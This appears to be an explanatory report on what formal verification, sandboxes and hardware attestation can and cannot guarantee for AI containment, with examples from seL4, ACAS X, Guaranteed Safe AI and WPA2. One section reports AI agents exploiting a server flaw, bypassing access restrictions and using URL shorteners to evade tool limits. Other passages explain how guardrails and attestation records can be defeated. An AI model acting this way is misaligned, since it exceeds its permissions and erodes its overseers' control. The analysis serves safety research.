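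For seL4, Spectre directly affects only confidentiality. The processor discards the results of a wrong guess, so the kernel still computes the right values and nobody's data changes. Spectre therefore doesn't affect functional correctness or integrity, and the published list includes the assumption about side channels only for confidentiality. A leak could still lead to unwanted changes later if an agent learned an administrator's password, logged in, and altered files with permissions the kernel accepts as valid.

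Rowhammer violates the published assumption that the hardware works as the model predicts, an assumption that can be true of one laptop and false of another. Spectre is a serious example of an attack that uses a timing channel, and the developers had already stated that the confidentiality proof did not cover timing channels.

### Did rowhammer defeat a verified sandbox?

Seaborn and Dullien also used rowhammer to escape from Native Client, a sandbox in Google's Chrome browser. Researchers had earlier verified a checker for Native Client, but whether the hardware fault undermined their proof depends on which version of Native Client Seaborn and Dullien attacked.

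Native Client let a web page supply machine code to run directly on the user's processor. A checker first inspected the code and rejected anything that might reach outside its assigned memory or call the operating system. The checker had to be right, but a contest run by Google showed that early versions had bugs attackers could exploit.

The check is difficult because instructions on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, vary in length. If a program jumps into the middle of an instruction, the processor starts reading there and may run a different, forbidden instruction. Native Client prevents this by requiring an instruction to begin at every 32nd byte. When a program calculates the destination of a jump, the instruction just before the jump must round the destination down to a multiple of 32. A jump to position 1,005, for example, goes to 992 instead, where the checker has confirmed that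 an allowed instruction begins.

Morrisett, Tan and colleagues described a verified checker for this policy in *RockSalt* (2012). The checker is about 80 lines long in Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. They proved that any program the checker accepts will read and write only its own data and run only its own code, provided it starts in a suitable environment.

The proof depends on a model of the x86 processor. Running more than 10 million instructions through both the model and a real chip did not reveal every mistake in the model. One bit was wrong in a rarely used encoding of the MOV instruction, and this was discovered only when an attempt to prove that every sequence of bytes has a single meaning failed.

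They then translated the checker by hand into fewer than 100 lines of C so that it would fit into Native Client. No proof covers the translation, but it agreed with Google's checker on more than 2,000 small test programs.

Morrisett and colleagues show that at every step of the program's execution, its code consists of the same bytes that the checker inspected. They prove this rather than assume it, but they do so in a model where memory changes only when an instruction writes to it. Rowhammer makes that premise false on some machines. Code can change after passing the check, and a single changed bit can make a safe instruction unsafe. For instance, a changed bit in the instructions that guard a calculated jump might make the program jump to a destination that has not been rounded down. Murray and van Oorschot's warning about assumptions built into a model applies here, because a reader who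 looked only at the theorem's stated conditions would not have found the premise about memory.

Seaborn and Dullien escaped from Native Client's 64-bit sandbox, but RockSalt's proof covers only 32-bit code without floating-point instructions. The 64-bit sandbox confines memory access by adding instructions to the program, while the 32-bit version relies on a feature of the processor. Their experiment showed that a premise of the RockSalt proof was false on some ordinary laptops, though it did not show that an attack on the 32-bit version would have worked.

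Google changed Native Client's checker to reject an instruction the attack had used. This made the sandbox safer, but Seaborn and Dullien noted that other methods might cause the same memory errors. The change also didn't protect the Linux kernel, which had no way to stop ordinary programs from using that instruction.

### Can hardware show which wrapper ran?

The discussion so far assumes that the operator is honest and wants the wrapper to work. But many people use agents that somebody else runs, and they can't see whether the promised wrapper is in place. A proof about the wrapper doesn't help them if the operator has switched it off.

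Attestation is meant to deal with this. It uses a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, to produce a signed record of the code that ran there. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, applied this to agents as follows:

1. The isolated area loads a published program that contains the guardrail, and computes *m*, a hash of the program. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the program changes.
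2. The developer loads a private agent, and the program passes the agent's inputs and outputs through the guardrail.
3. When the agent has answered a user's message *x* with a response *r*, the program computes a second hash, *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*).
4. The platform signs *m* and *d* with a key that the developer doesn't have.
5. The user computes the same hashes from the published program and the conversation, compares them, and checks the signature.

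If everything matches, the user has good evidence that this program produced this response to this message. Unlike the seL4 proof, this kind of "proof" is a cryptographic record of a particular event, and it does not establish that the guardrail follows a specification. The two kinds could support each other if the published program were a verified wrapper. The theorem would describe what the program does, and attestation would give evidence that the operator was running it.

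Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They altered the guardrail's code ten times and the signed record and the response 100 times each, and the user's check detected every change. With the isolated area, guardrail checks and responses took 34% longer on average. The machine cost 19 cents an hour, about 18 times as much as a small ordinary one.

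The paper warns that a valid record "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety". Its guardrail for harmful content was Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies text. In the paper's test, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe examples, so a user could receive an unsafe response with a valid record attached. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also test outputs against it until something harmful gets through.

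Even with the isolated area, other things must be taken on trust. In the experiments, Llama Guard ran on an outside service, and the program inside the area sent it text and acted on the answer. The record therefore covers the code that made the request, but not the model that judged the text. *m* doesn't cover the developer's agent either, because the agent is loaded later. If a flaw in the published program let the agent run commands inside the area, the agent could bypass the guardrail while the record remained valid. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the developer's part to prompts that cannot run as code.

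Finally, the user has to trust Amazon to measure the program correctly and protect the signing key. Physical attacks published in 2025 are relevant to this last premise. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that sits between a server's memory and its motherboard and records the encrypted data passing between them. The researchers built it from second-hand parts for under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

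Researchers extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date. Anyone with such a key can sign a false record that a program ran in an isolated area. The researchers also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running unprotected workloads, and extracted other signing keys from a protected virtual machine on an AMD processor.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that the attacks require physical access to the server and control of its operating-system kernel, but argues that secure enclaves are supposed to withstand that. The manufacturers disagree. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) reaffirms that such physical attacks are out of scope for its products, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigation, for the same reason.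 Chuang and colleagues attribute the problem partly to customers, who often use these products to avoid trusting the server's operator, even though the manufacturers rely on that operator for physical security.

Whether a guardrail's record can be trusted depends on who has physical access to the machine. In the system that Jin and colleagues built, the potential cheat is the developer, who rents a server in Amazon's data centre and can't attach anything to its memory. Chuang and colleagues attacked Intel, AMD and Nvidia technology and did not report breaking Amazon's Nitro. AWS states that its operators have no mechanism for accessing customers' instances on Nitro, but users have to trust the company on this. If the developer ran the same software on an Intel server in his own office, he could extract a key and forge a record saying that the guardrail had run. Some services have responded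 to the attacks by checking that a server is in a secure data centre. The server's location is then another premise that the signed record of the code cannot establish.

### What can the agent reach beyond the machine?

Even if the hardware were perfect, assumptions about other computers would remain unverified. A kernel can confine an agent to one network connection, but the effects of using that connection depend on the computers at the other end.

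Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives examples from tests and everyday use at the company. In different cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September. Its description of these cases does not mention a verified wrapper.

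It is hard to predict what a connection will let an agent do. A wrapper might permit web browsing on the premise that browsing only collects information, but submitting a form can affect the people who receive it. A rule that filters requests by address also works only if the address shows where the request will end up. If the rule permits a URL shortener and the wrapper doesn't check where each short link leads, the agent could reach a site the rule was meant to exclude.

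The July incidents involved a more basic mistake. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet, and the company's models gained unauthorised access to real systems. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations in October. The company no longer needs to predict how a model will behave on other people's websites during those tests, but it does need to make sure that the connection is really off, a premise that was false in July.

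Anthropic has also searched records of its recent evaluations for signs of escape. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports no case in which a model broke through the boundary of its sandbox software to reach outside resources. The search did find several misconfigurations that models had used, none of which led to the compromise of an outside system. The search relied on automated monitors, which may have missed something. Still, it suggests that an operator concerned about today's agents should check the sandbox's settings before worrying about charge leaking between memory cells.

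## What if the model of the physical world is wrong?

A wrapper can also stand between a controller and a machine that moves. For example, the controller might be a neural network that nobody can prove safe, driving a car, and the wrapper might be a small verified monitor that overrides the network whenever the car could otherwise become unable to stop in time. To decide when to override, the monitor needs a plant model, like the 8-inch figure in the lift example. A wrong plant model can affect every decision the monitor makes until conditions change, whereas a wrong label affects decisions about one file.

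### A braking monitor on a wet road

Suppose a car is heading for a stationary obstacle at speed *v*. After the monitor orders an emergency stop, the brakes take *t* seconds to respond and then slow the car at a steady rate *a*. The distance the car needs is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

The first term is the distance the car covers before the brakes respond, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 8 m/s², the car needs 10 + 25 = 35 m. The monitor repeats one rule many times a second:

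```
if the obstacle is more than d away, leave the controller in charge
otherwise, brake
```

The proof has two cases, like the one for the file guard. While the obstacle is more than 35 m away, the car can still stop, so it doesn't matter what the controller does. When the distance falls to 35 m, the monitor brakes, and according to the equation the car stops by the time it reaches the obstacle. A real monitor also has to allow for the distance the car covers, and any speed it gains, before the next check. The proof needs no premise about the controller, just as Moon and Varshney's needed none about the language model.

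Now suppose rain has made the road slippery and the brakes can manage only 4 m/s². The car needs 10 + 50 = 60 m, but the monitor still calculates with 8 m/s² and waits until the obstacle is 35 m away. The car covers 10 m before the brakes respond and has 25 m left. It hits the obstacle at

√(20² − 2 × 4 × 25) = √200 ≈ 14 m/s

or about 51 km/h. The proof is untouched, because it concerns a car that brakes at 8 m/s². The monitor also did exactly what its specification required.

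Other errors in the model or the measurements have similar effects. Each row of this table changes one thing and leaves the rest of the example as it was:

| What differs from the model | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| The road allows braking of 4 m/s², not 8 | 14.1 m/s |
| The brakes take 1 second to respond, not 0.5 | 12.6 m/s |
| The speedometer reads 18 m/s when the car is doing 20 | 9.6 m/s |

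In the last row, the monitor calculates a stopping distance of about 29 m, so it brakes 6 m too late. A 10% error in one reading is enough to cause a serious crash, because the monitor is designed to let the controller go right up to the limit.

The designer could add a margin by assuming that the car can brake at only 4 m/s² on every road. The monitor would then be safe in this rain, but on a dry road it would take over at 60 m when 35 m would be enough. For ice that allows only 1 m/s², the distance is 210 m, and a car that stayed that far from every obstacle could hardly drive in a city. A cautious figure makes the premise true on more roads but makes the car less useful. It also doesn't make stopping safe, and that premise is false on a level crossing.

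### What did the ACAS X proofs establish?

Researchers have applied the same kind of reasoning to ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed as a successor to the existing system, TCAS. ACAS X advises the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed, but never to turn. Its designers estimated how likely aircraft are to climb, descend or turn, and an optimisation program then scored each piece of advice in each situation. The scores are stored in a huge table, where the system looks them up in flight.

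Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, worked with the development team to find out when the table's advice is safe. They counted it as a near collision if the other aircraft, called the intruder, came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Their plant model took these things as given:

- The system knows the position and velocity of both aircraft exactly.
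- The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, without turning or changing its rate of climb.
- The pilot's own aircraft also keeps a straight horizontal course at constant speed.
- The pilot starts to comply within 5 seconds, with a vertical acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity. If the system strengthens earlier advice, the pilot responds within 3 seconds and with at least a third of gravity.
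- The pilot keeps following the advice until the system issues something else.

For each piece of advice, Jeannin and colleagues worked out a safe region, the set of situations in which following the advice prevents a near collision. For advice to climb, let *r* be the horizontal distance between the aircraft, *s* the speed at which it shrinks, and *h* the intruder's starting height above the pilot's aircraft. Let *c*(*t*) be the least that the pilot's aircraft can have climbed, relative to the intruder, after *t* seconds. The situation is safe if, at every future time *t*,

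|r − st| > 500 or c(t) − h > 100

At every moment, the aircraft must be more than 500 feet apart horizontally, or the pilot must be more than 100 feet above the intruder.

Suppose two aircraft are flying level towards each other at the same height, with the gap closing at 800 feet per second. One is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. If the pilot immediately accelerates upward at a quarter of gravity, the aircraft needs about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet. The gap shrinks by 4,440 feet in that time, so the advice is safe only if the aircraft start at least 4,940 feet apart. If the pilot flies level for another five seconds before responding, the minimum distance rises to 8,940 feet. The full model requires an even greater distance, because the pilot may drift the wrong way during the delay.

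The main theorem has this form, which *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) sets out in nearly the same way:

(initial conditions ∧ safe region) → [(advise; accelerate; fly)*] no near collision

The star means the steps in round brackets can repeat any number of times, and the square brackets mean the conclusion holds after every possible run. New advice must also pass the safe-region test. Jeannin and colleagues checked the proof with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion.

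This theorem is about the safe regions, not ACAS X itself, so the researchers compared those regions with the advice in the ACAS X table at all 648,591,384,375 grid points. They counted a point as a counterexample if the table's advice failed the safety test and some other advice would have passed. With a pilot who takes 3 seconds to respond, they found about 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3% of the points. The other 97.7% were not all safe, since they include points where no available advice would have passed. The 2.3% is also not a failure rate in flight, because aircraft don't encounter all grid points equally often and the designers placed the points more densely where danger is greater.

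In one counterexample, the intruder is 4,000 feet away from the pilot's aircraft and 1,200 feet above it. The intruder is descending at 3,000 feet per minute while the pilot climbs at the same rate. If neither changes course, they reach the same height well before they meet, then pass about 1,000 feet apart vertically. The table's advice is "do not climb". A pilot who obeys levels off and passes within 67 feet of the intruder. Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began improving that estimate.

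Most of the counterexamples were less alarming. The model assumed that a pilot would follow the first piece of advice forever, whereas ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) therefore accepted advice that the system could still correct. The number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. The first model was too pessimistic in this respect, which produced false alarms.

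The assumption of exact knowledge has the opposite effect, because a sensor error could lead the system to place an aircraft inside a safe region when it is actually outside. Jeannin and colleagues call perfect knowledge unrealistic. They describe the comparison as a thorough test of the table rather than a verification, because they checked only the grid points and ACAS X interpolates between them in flight. They suggested making the safe regions part of the system, for example by replacing any advice that falls outside them. The regions would then serve the same purpose as the braking monitor and depend on the plant model in the same way.

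Later work relaxed some of the premises. *Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Dynamics* (2017) extended the approach to accelerating vertical motion. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) objected that earlier analyses had severely restricted the intruder's manoeuvres. They modelled the encounter as a game in which the intruder makes its own decisions and may get in the way, perhaps out of confusion. Proofs also take less work to redo now. The original proof took hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which presents a method that derives the formulas for the safe region automatically. This makes it easier to try a different premise, but somebody still has to find out how pilots and intruders actually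 behave.

### The 1993 Warsaw accident

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in heavy rain at Warsaw, ran off the end of the runway and hit an earth bank. Two of the 70 people on board died. The accident is a clear example of software that followed its rule while a premise about the world was false. It was not a failure of a proof, because nobody had formally verified the braking logic.

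Two of the aircraft's ways of slowing down would be very dangerous in the air. Reverse thrust directs the engines' thrust forwards, and ground spoilers are panels on the wings that destroy lift. The software therefore blocked both until the sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. For the spoilers, the rule was roughly

on the ground ⇔ (enough load on both main landing-gear legs) or (wheels turning faster than 72 knots)

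Reverse thrust depended only on the load on the landing gear. The crew had received a warning of shifting winds and landed fast, with the aircraft banked to one side. The right wheels touched down about nine seconds before the left ones, so there was too little load on the left leg. The right wheels slid over a film of water and did not spin fast enough to release the spoilers. By the time the left wheels touched down and the software released the spoilers and reversers, the aircraft had passed the middle of the runway. Polish investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions but also noted that the aircraft's design had limited the use of its brakes.

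The rule contains two premises. The first is that the aircraft is on the ground whenever the sensors give the required readings, which prevents reverse thrust in flight. The second is that the sensors give those readings whenever the aircraft is on the ground, which lets the pilots brake. At Warsaw, the first premise was true, but the second was false for nine seconds.

A proof that the software never releases the reversers in flight would need only the first premise. It would have been valid but irrelevant to this accident. Moon and Varshney's theorem likewise allows a framework to refuse everything. Refusing to delete a file usually does little harm, but doing nothing is dangerous when an aircraft is moving at 130 knots on a wet runway.

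### Why are failures in service so hard to find?

There are extremely few documented cases of a formally verified vehicle or aircraft controller failing in service because its model of the physical system was wrong. The ACAS X counterexamples came from a table still in development. The US military's HACMS programme put verified software, including seL4, on real systems such as a crewed helicopter. According to the UK government's research programme on mathematical safety guarantees, the software held up under sustained attack. However, attacks by hackers test the software, not a model of flight.

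The 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, comes closest to an example of a proved system failing because a premise about the world was false. In 1997 John Lygeros and Nancy Lynch had published a hand-written proof about TCAS, the collision-avoidance system used on aircraft. It gave a minimum vertical separation between two aircraft, assuming one received advice to climb and the other to descend. At Überlingen TCAS did issue opposite advice, but an air traffic controller had told one crew to descend, and they obeyed him even though TCAS advised them to climb. The proof covered an idealised version of the algorithm, not the equipment on board. Even a proof about that equipment would have had to assume that pilots follow its advice.

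The scarcity of known cases is only weak evidence that plant models are reliable, because few vehicles have had such proofs for long. Accident investigators also have little reason to mention a proof. A report on the car in the braking example would probably list a wet road and excessive speed as the causes, even if an engineer had proved the monitor correct for a dry road.

### World model, specification and verifier

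A car's brakes need only a few numbers. An AI system that writes emails, orders chemicals or runs a supply chain can affect far more of the world, so its plant model would have to cover more too. In May 2024 a group led by David Dalrymple, often known as davidad, proposed building AI safety on such models. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues define a family of designs with three parts:

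- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable.
- The verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a quantitative guarantee.

In effect, this is a containment wrapper whose policy is about the consequences of an action. PocketFlow's verified loop only has to compare a file path with a folder name, but guaranteeing that an order of chemicals will hurt nobody requires a model of what happens after the order goes out.

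The definition allows a single world model, a set of them or a probability distribution over them. The braking car, 35 m from the obstacle, shows the difference:

| World model | Braking | Guarantee at 35 m |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 8 m/s² | The car will stop in time |
| Set of models | Anything from 4 to 8 m/s² | None, because the worst case needs 60 m |
| Distribution | 8 m/s² with probability 95%, 4 m/s² with probability 5% | At least a 95% chance of stopping in time |

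A guarantee proved for a set of models covers the car on any road within the range. A guarantee proved for a distribution of models is more flexible, but the probabilities must also be right. If it rains on 5% of days, the 95% figure is a fair average over the year but a very poor guide to how safe the car is in the rain.

According to the paper, the model of the world can be incomplete, but it should cover every future effect relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should also overapproximate those effects conservatively, which means allowing for more than can really happen. For example, a model that allows braking decelerations from 4 to 8 m/s² is conservative for a road where braking never falls below 5 m/s².

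Models of richer environments can be learned from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model as they act and build a simpler symbolic version of it for verification. It cites research showing that the error in this simplification can be measured. The measurement is most informative about conditions like those in the data, so a model learned on dry roads might have a small measured error and still be wrong in the rain. Yu's review *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish that a world model is safe. Errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or execution, and later updates can make them persist.

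### Dickson's objections and the replies

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, by Andrew Dickson, gives the most detailed critique. Dickson expects guarantees, at best, about rough approximations of the physical world, and only over short periods. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to check that bugs would not make the onboard software fail, but the tool did not cover the landing. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for around 20% of the risk. Removing every software fault would therefore only reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

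Nora Ammann, who was then helping to run a research programme based on Dalrymple's ideas, answered this critic in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agrees that the guarantees are about a model and that no model is perfect. She thinks the model must be sound, meaning that everything it implies is true, but it doesn't need to be exact. For example, if a model implies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and that is true, engineers can rely on it without knowing the temperature.

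This is a good answer to the objection that a model must be perfect to be useful. A car that brakes at 5.3 m/s² satisfies a bound of "at least 4 m/s²", so the monitor doesn't need the exact figure. But somebody still has to establish the bound. Engineers can do this for brakes by testing tyres on wet roads, but it is hard to see what the bound would be for a person reading a persuasive message. One commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. "The reader might do anything" is sound, but a verifier that used it would have to block every message.

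One of the paper's examples is a machine that makes DNA to order, where the goal is to prove that the risk of harmful use stays below a set bound. Dickson's second objection, about complexity, is that predicting what a new virus would do to people requires simulating the whole human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly compares asking for such a proof to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

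A commenter on Dickson's essay thought he had attacked a stronger claim than the proposals make. The proposals also include narrower goals, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That goal is much more realistic, because software can compare an order with a list of known sequences. The safety claim then depends on the list, and a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed would pass the check, much as the Chinese embassy in Belgrade passed a check against databases that still had its old address. The narrower goal removes the need to simulate a body but gives up the protection against new viruses that made the original goal attractive.

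The third objection is that even a perfect model needs data on the state of the world at the start. Dickson points out that researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Ammann replies that only a deterministic model needs complete starting data, and that a model that allows for a range of possibilities needs less. She seems to be right about physical quantities, since the braking monitor doesn't need the position of every drop of water on the road. Her reply is weaker where a small difference at the start can lead to a completely different outcome, because the range of possibilities may then be too wide to rule anything out.

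By contrast, Steve Omohundro, co-author of another proposal that Dickson criticised, argued in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physicists already have a complete formal account of everyday physics, and that engineers can design systems so that their safety is provable. Another commenter objected that engineers can't derive most of what they use from fundamental physics, so they measure how friction or semiconductors behave and build separate approximations for each. This objection applies to the braking example, where the figure of 4 m/s² would come from a test track. Omohundro's point about design is stronger, because a designer can choose a program for which the proof is easy, even though proving the same thing about an arbitrary program may be impossible.

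The same reply applies to some theoretical limits. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports a proof that even simplified forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, and nobody knows a method that solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case. Designers may be able to avoid the hard cases, but not all of them if the system has to deal with other people's systems. A third commenter asked how one would prove that a program never sends a harmless-looking series of requests that sets off an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. The proof would need a model of every server the program might contact, including its bugs.

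### Zero risk, short horizons and better AI

Some of the dispute is about how strong the guarantees are supposed to be. Dickson reads the proponents as promising failure rates of 0%. Agustín Martínez Suñé replied that the approach does not rely on eliminating all risk, because a specification can limit the probability of harm without excluding it. Ammann lists several grades of guarantee. A proof might show that two subsystems never run at the same time, or that the chance of overheating is at most 1%. A weaker proof might show only that an estimate would approach a correct bound given enough computing time. All of these guarantees depend on the world model, so a proven bound of 1% is no more reliable than the model used to prove it.

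Ammann also regards short periods as less of a handicap than Dickson does. Engineers can pair an advanced controller with a simple backup, and verify only that the next couple of steps leave the system in a state from which the backup can recover. The braking monitor works this way, checking only that the car can still stop, not that the whole journey will be safe. This works well for systems with a safe state that the backup can reach. It helps less with an agent that sends emails, since switching the agent off doesn't recall a message that somebody has read.

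Proponents would add checks during operation, so that the backup takes over when observations no longer match the world model. One critic in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* liked this idea but thought it pointless for anybody who really had a guarantee. That objection seems mistaken, because the guarantee is that the system is safe if the model is right, and the checks test that condition. The same critic considered it absurd to claim that useful sound overapproximations were feasible at all. This objection is harder to answer in general. Engineers use sound bounds for brakes and aircraft, but nobody has yet produced one for people or societies that would let a verifier approve anything interesting.

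Dickson expected that advances in AI would not help much with formal models until it was too late. Omohundro cited experts who thought AI would match a human PhD at proving theorems by 2026, which it has. This favours the proponents on the difficulty of producing proofs, but much less on the accuracy of models of the physical system. A better theorem prover can quickly work out the consequences of a braking rate of 4 m/s², but a person or a sensor has to detect rain, which changes how fast a vehicle can brake.

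### What has the Safeguarded AI programme done?

The main practical test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched in 2024 at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine teams that were to develop methods for quantitative guarantees, two of them led from Oxford.

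Building a world model can take a lot of groundwork. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the team on one funded project interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, then built a library of mathematical models of the processes they described. The team is now working with industrial partners to build and test applications.

The programme has since changed direction twice. In November 2025, it cancelled a funding round for specialised AI systems shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so the abilities he had planned to pay for would probably arrive anyway. The programme redirected the round's £18 million to tools for writing and checking formal models.

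In the second change, ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that combine software with physical processes, and moved its focus to cybersecurity. The first-round projects will run to their scheduled end. The agency said that AI had advanced faster than it had projected, and that its hope that high-risk AI might not become openly available had proved false. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. She has replaced Dalrymple as director, and he is now a technical adviser.

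By December 2026, the programme was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. In cybersecurity, the "world" is mostly software, which engineers can describe far more exactly than a road or a human body, but proofs still rely on premises about hardware, as the seL4 proofs show.

Ammann expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The plan therefore includes tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. It leaves energy grids, medical devices and transport for later, with designs that add a monitor and a backup controller to the main controller. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, so it may have little time for them. ARIA did not attribute the change of direction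 to any failure of physical modelling, so the change does not vindicate Dickson. But it delays the evidence that could settle his argument with the proponents, which would be a guarantee about a complicated physical system and several years of that system in use.

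## How have proved security protocols failed in use?

Guarantees about complicated physical systems are too new to have a track record, but security protocols have a long one. A security protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages over a network that an attacker may control. For decades, some researchers have proved theorems about these protocols while others have looked for attacks on them.

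### What does a protocol proof model?

A protocol proof starts from a model of the messages, the attacker, and the secrets each party holds. Suppose Alice and Bob share a key *k*, and Alice sends Bob one encrypted instruction *m*:

- **Messages:** Alice sends enc(*m*, *k*). Anyone with *k* can recover *m* from it, and nobody else can learn anything from it.
- **Attacker:** He can read, block, delay or repeat any message, and send any message he can build from what he knows.
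- **Secrets:** Alice and Bob know *k*, and the attacker does not.

The theorem is that the attacker never learns *m*. He could learn it only by decrypting enc(*m*, *k*), which requires *k*. He starts without *k* and no message reveals it, so no sequence of steps gives him *m*.

If Bob has lent the key to a friend, a premise of the proof is false. Even when the premises hold, the theorem may not rule out every harmful attack. If *m* is "pay Carol £100", an attacker can deliver the message twice without learning *m*, and Bob may pay twice.

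Real protocols allow far too many sequences of steps to check by hand. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, used Tamarin, a program that takes a protocol as a list of rules and searches for either a proof or an attack. A typical property is

Installed(user, key) at time t₁ ⇒ there is no time t₂ at which the attacker knows the key

for every user, key and t₁.

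Other proofs treat messages as strings of bits and measure the attacker's chance of success in a game. Schwenk, Bäumer and Brinkmann (2026), in *Formally Modeling the Terrapin Attack on SSH*, define a game with a hidden bit *b*. The attacker can find out *b* only by getting the receiver to accept a message that differs from the one sent in that position. Blind guessing works half the time, so the measure is

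advantage = |P(the attacker names b correctly) − ½|

A security theorem states that the attacker's advantage in the game is tiny if the underlying cipher is sound. The theorem covers only the moves in the game, so it does not apply to information that a real receiver leaks but the game's receiver does not.

### WPA2 and the key that clients installed twice

In 2017, WPA2 protected all modern password-protected Wi-Fi networks. A laptop joins such a network through a handshake of four messages:

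1. The access point sends a random number.
2. The laptop replies with its own random number. Each side combines the two numbers with a secret they already share, such as one based on the Wi-Fi password, to derive a session key.
3. The access point sends a message that shows it has the session key.
4. The laptop installs the key, meaning that it gets ready to encrypt with it, and sends a confirmation. The access point then installs the key too.

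*A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) formally proved, among other results, that the two sides of this handshake authenticate each other and that the session key stays secret.

A separate part of WPA2 encrypts the traffic. It combines each message *m* with a stream of bits *s*, computed from the key *k* and a counter *n* that goes up with every message:

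c = m ⊕ s(k, n)

If two messages use the same key and counter value, XORing the ciphertexts cancels out the keystreams and leaves c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂. An attacker who can guess one message can then work out the other. Cryptographers had also proved this kind of encryption secure, but only on the premise that the counter values never repeat, as the blog post *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) points out.

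Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found that the counter values used in Wi-Fi encryption could repeat. Wireless messages often get lost, so an access point that receives no confirmation sends the third handshake message again. The Wi-Fi standard let the laptop respond by reinstalling the same key, which reset the counter to its starting value. An attacker could cause this by blocking the confirmation, but ordinary radio interference could also cause it.

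Vanhoef's (2017) slides, *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, list both proofs among the reasons the handshake had appeared secure. He and Piessens said that their attacks did not contradict the proved properties, because the attacker never learns the session key. But the proofs did not model when a party installs a key. Software on some Linux and Android devices erased the key from memory after installing it, as a remark in the standard suggested, and then installed an all-zero key when it received the repeated message. The negotiated key was still secret, but its secrecy no longer protected the device's traffic because the device had stopped using it.

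One theorem covered the handshake and another covered the encryption, but nobody had proved that the handshake met the condition the encryption needed. Wrappers built from separately verified parts can have the same gap. The integrity theorem for seL4 requires that isolated programs have no write access to each other's memory, and a proof about the file guard does not establish that.

Cremers and colleagues identify three simplifications in the 2005 proof, any one of which was enough to hide the attack. The proof left out the properties of the encryption. The only counter it modelled was the sequence number for group keys. It also modelled the handshake as a fixed sequence of steps, with no paths by which a device can go back and repeat one.

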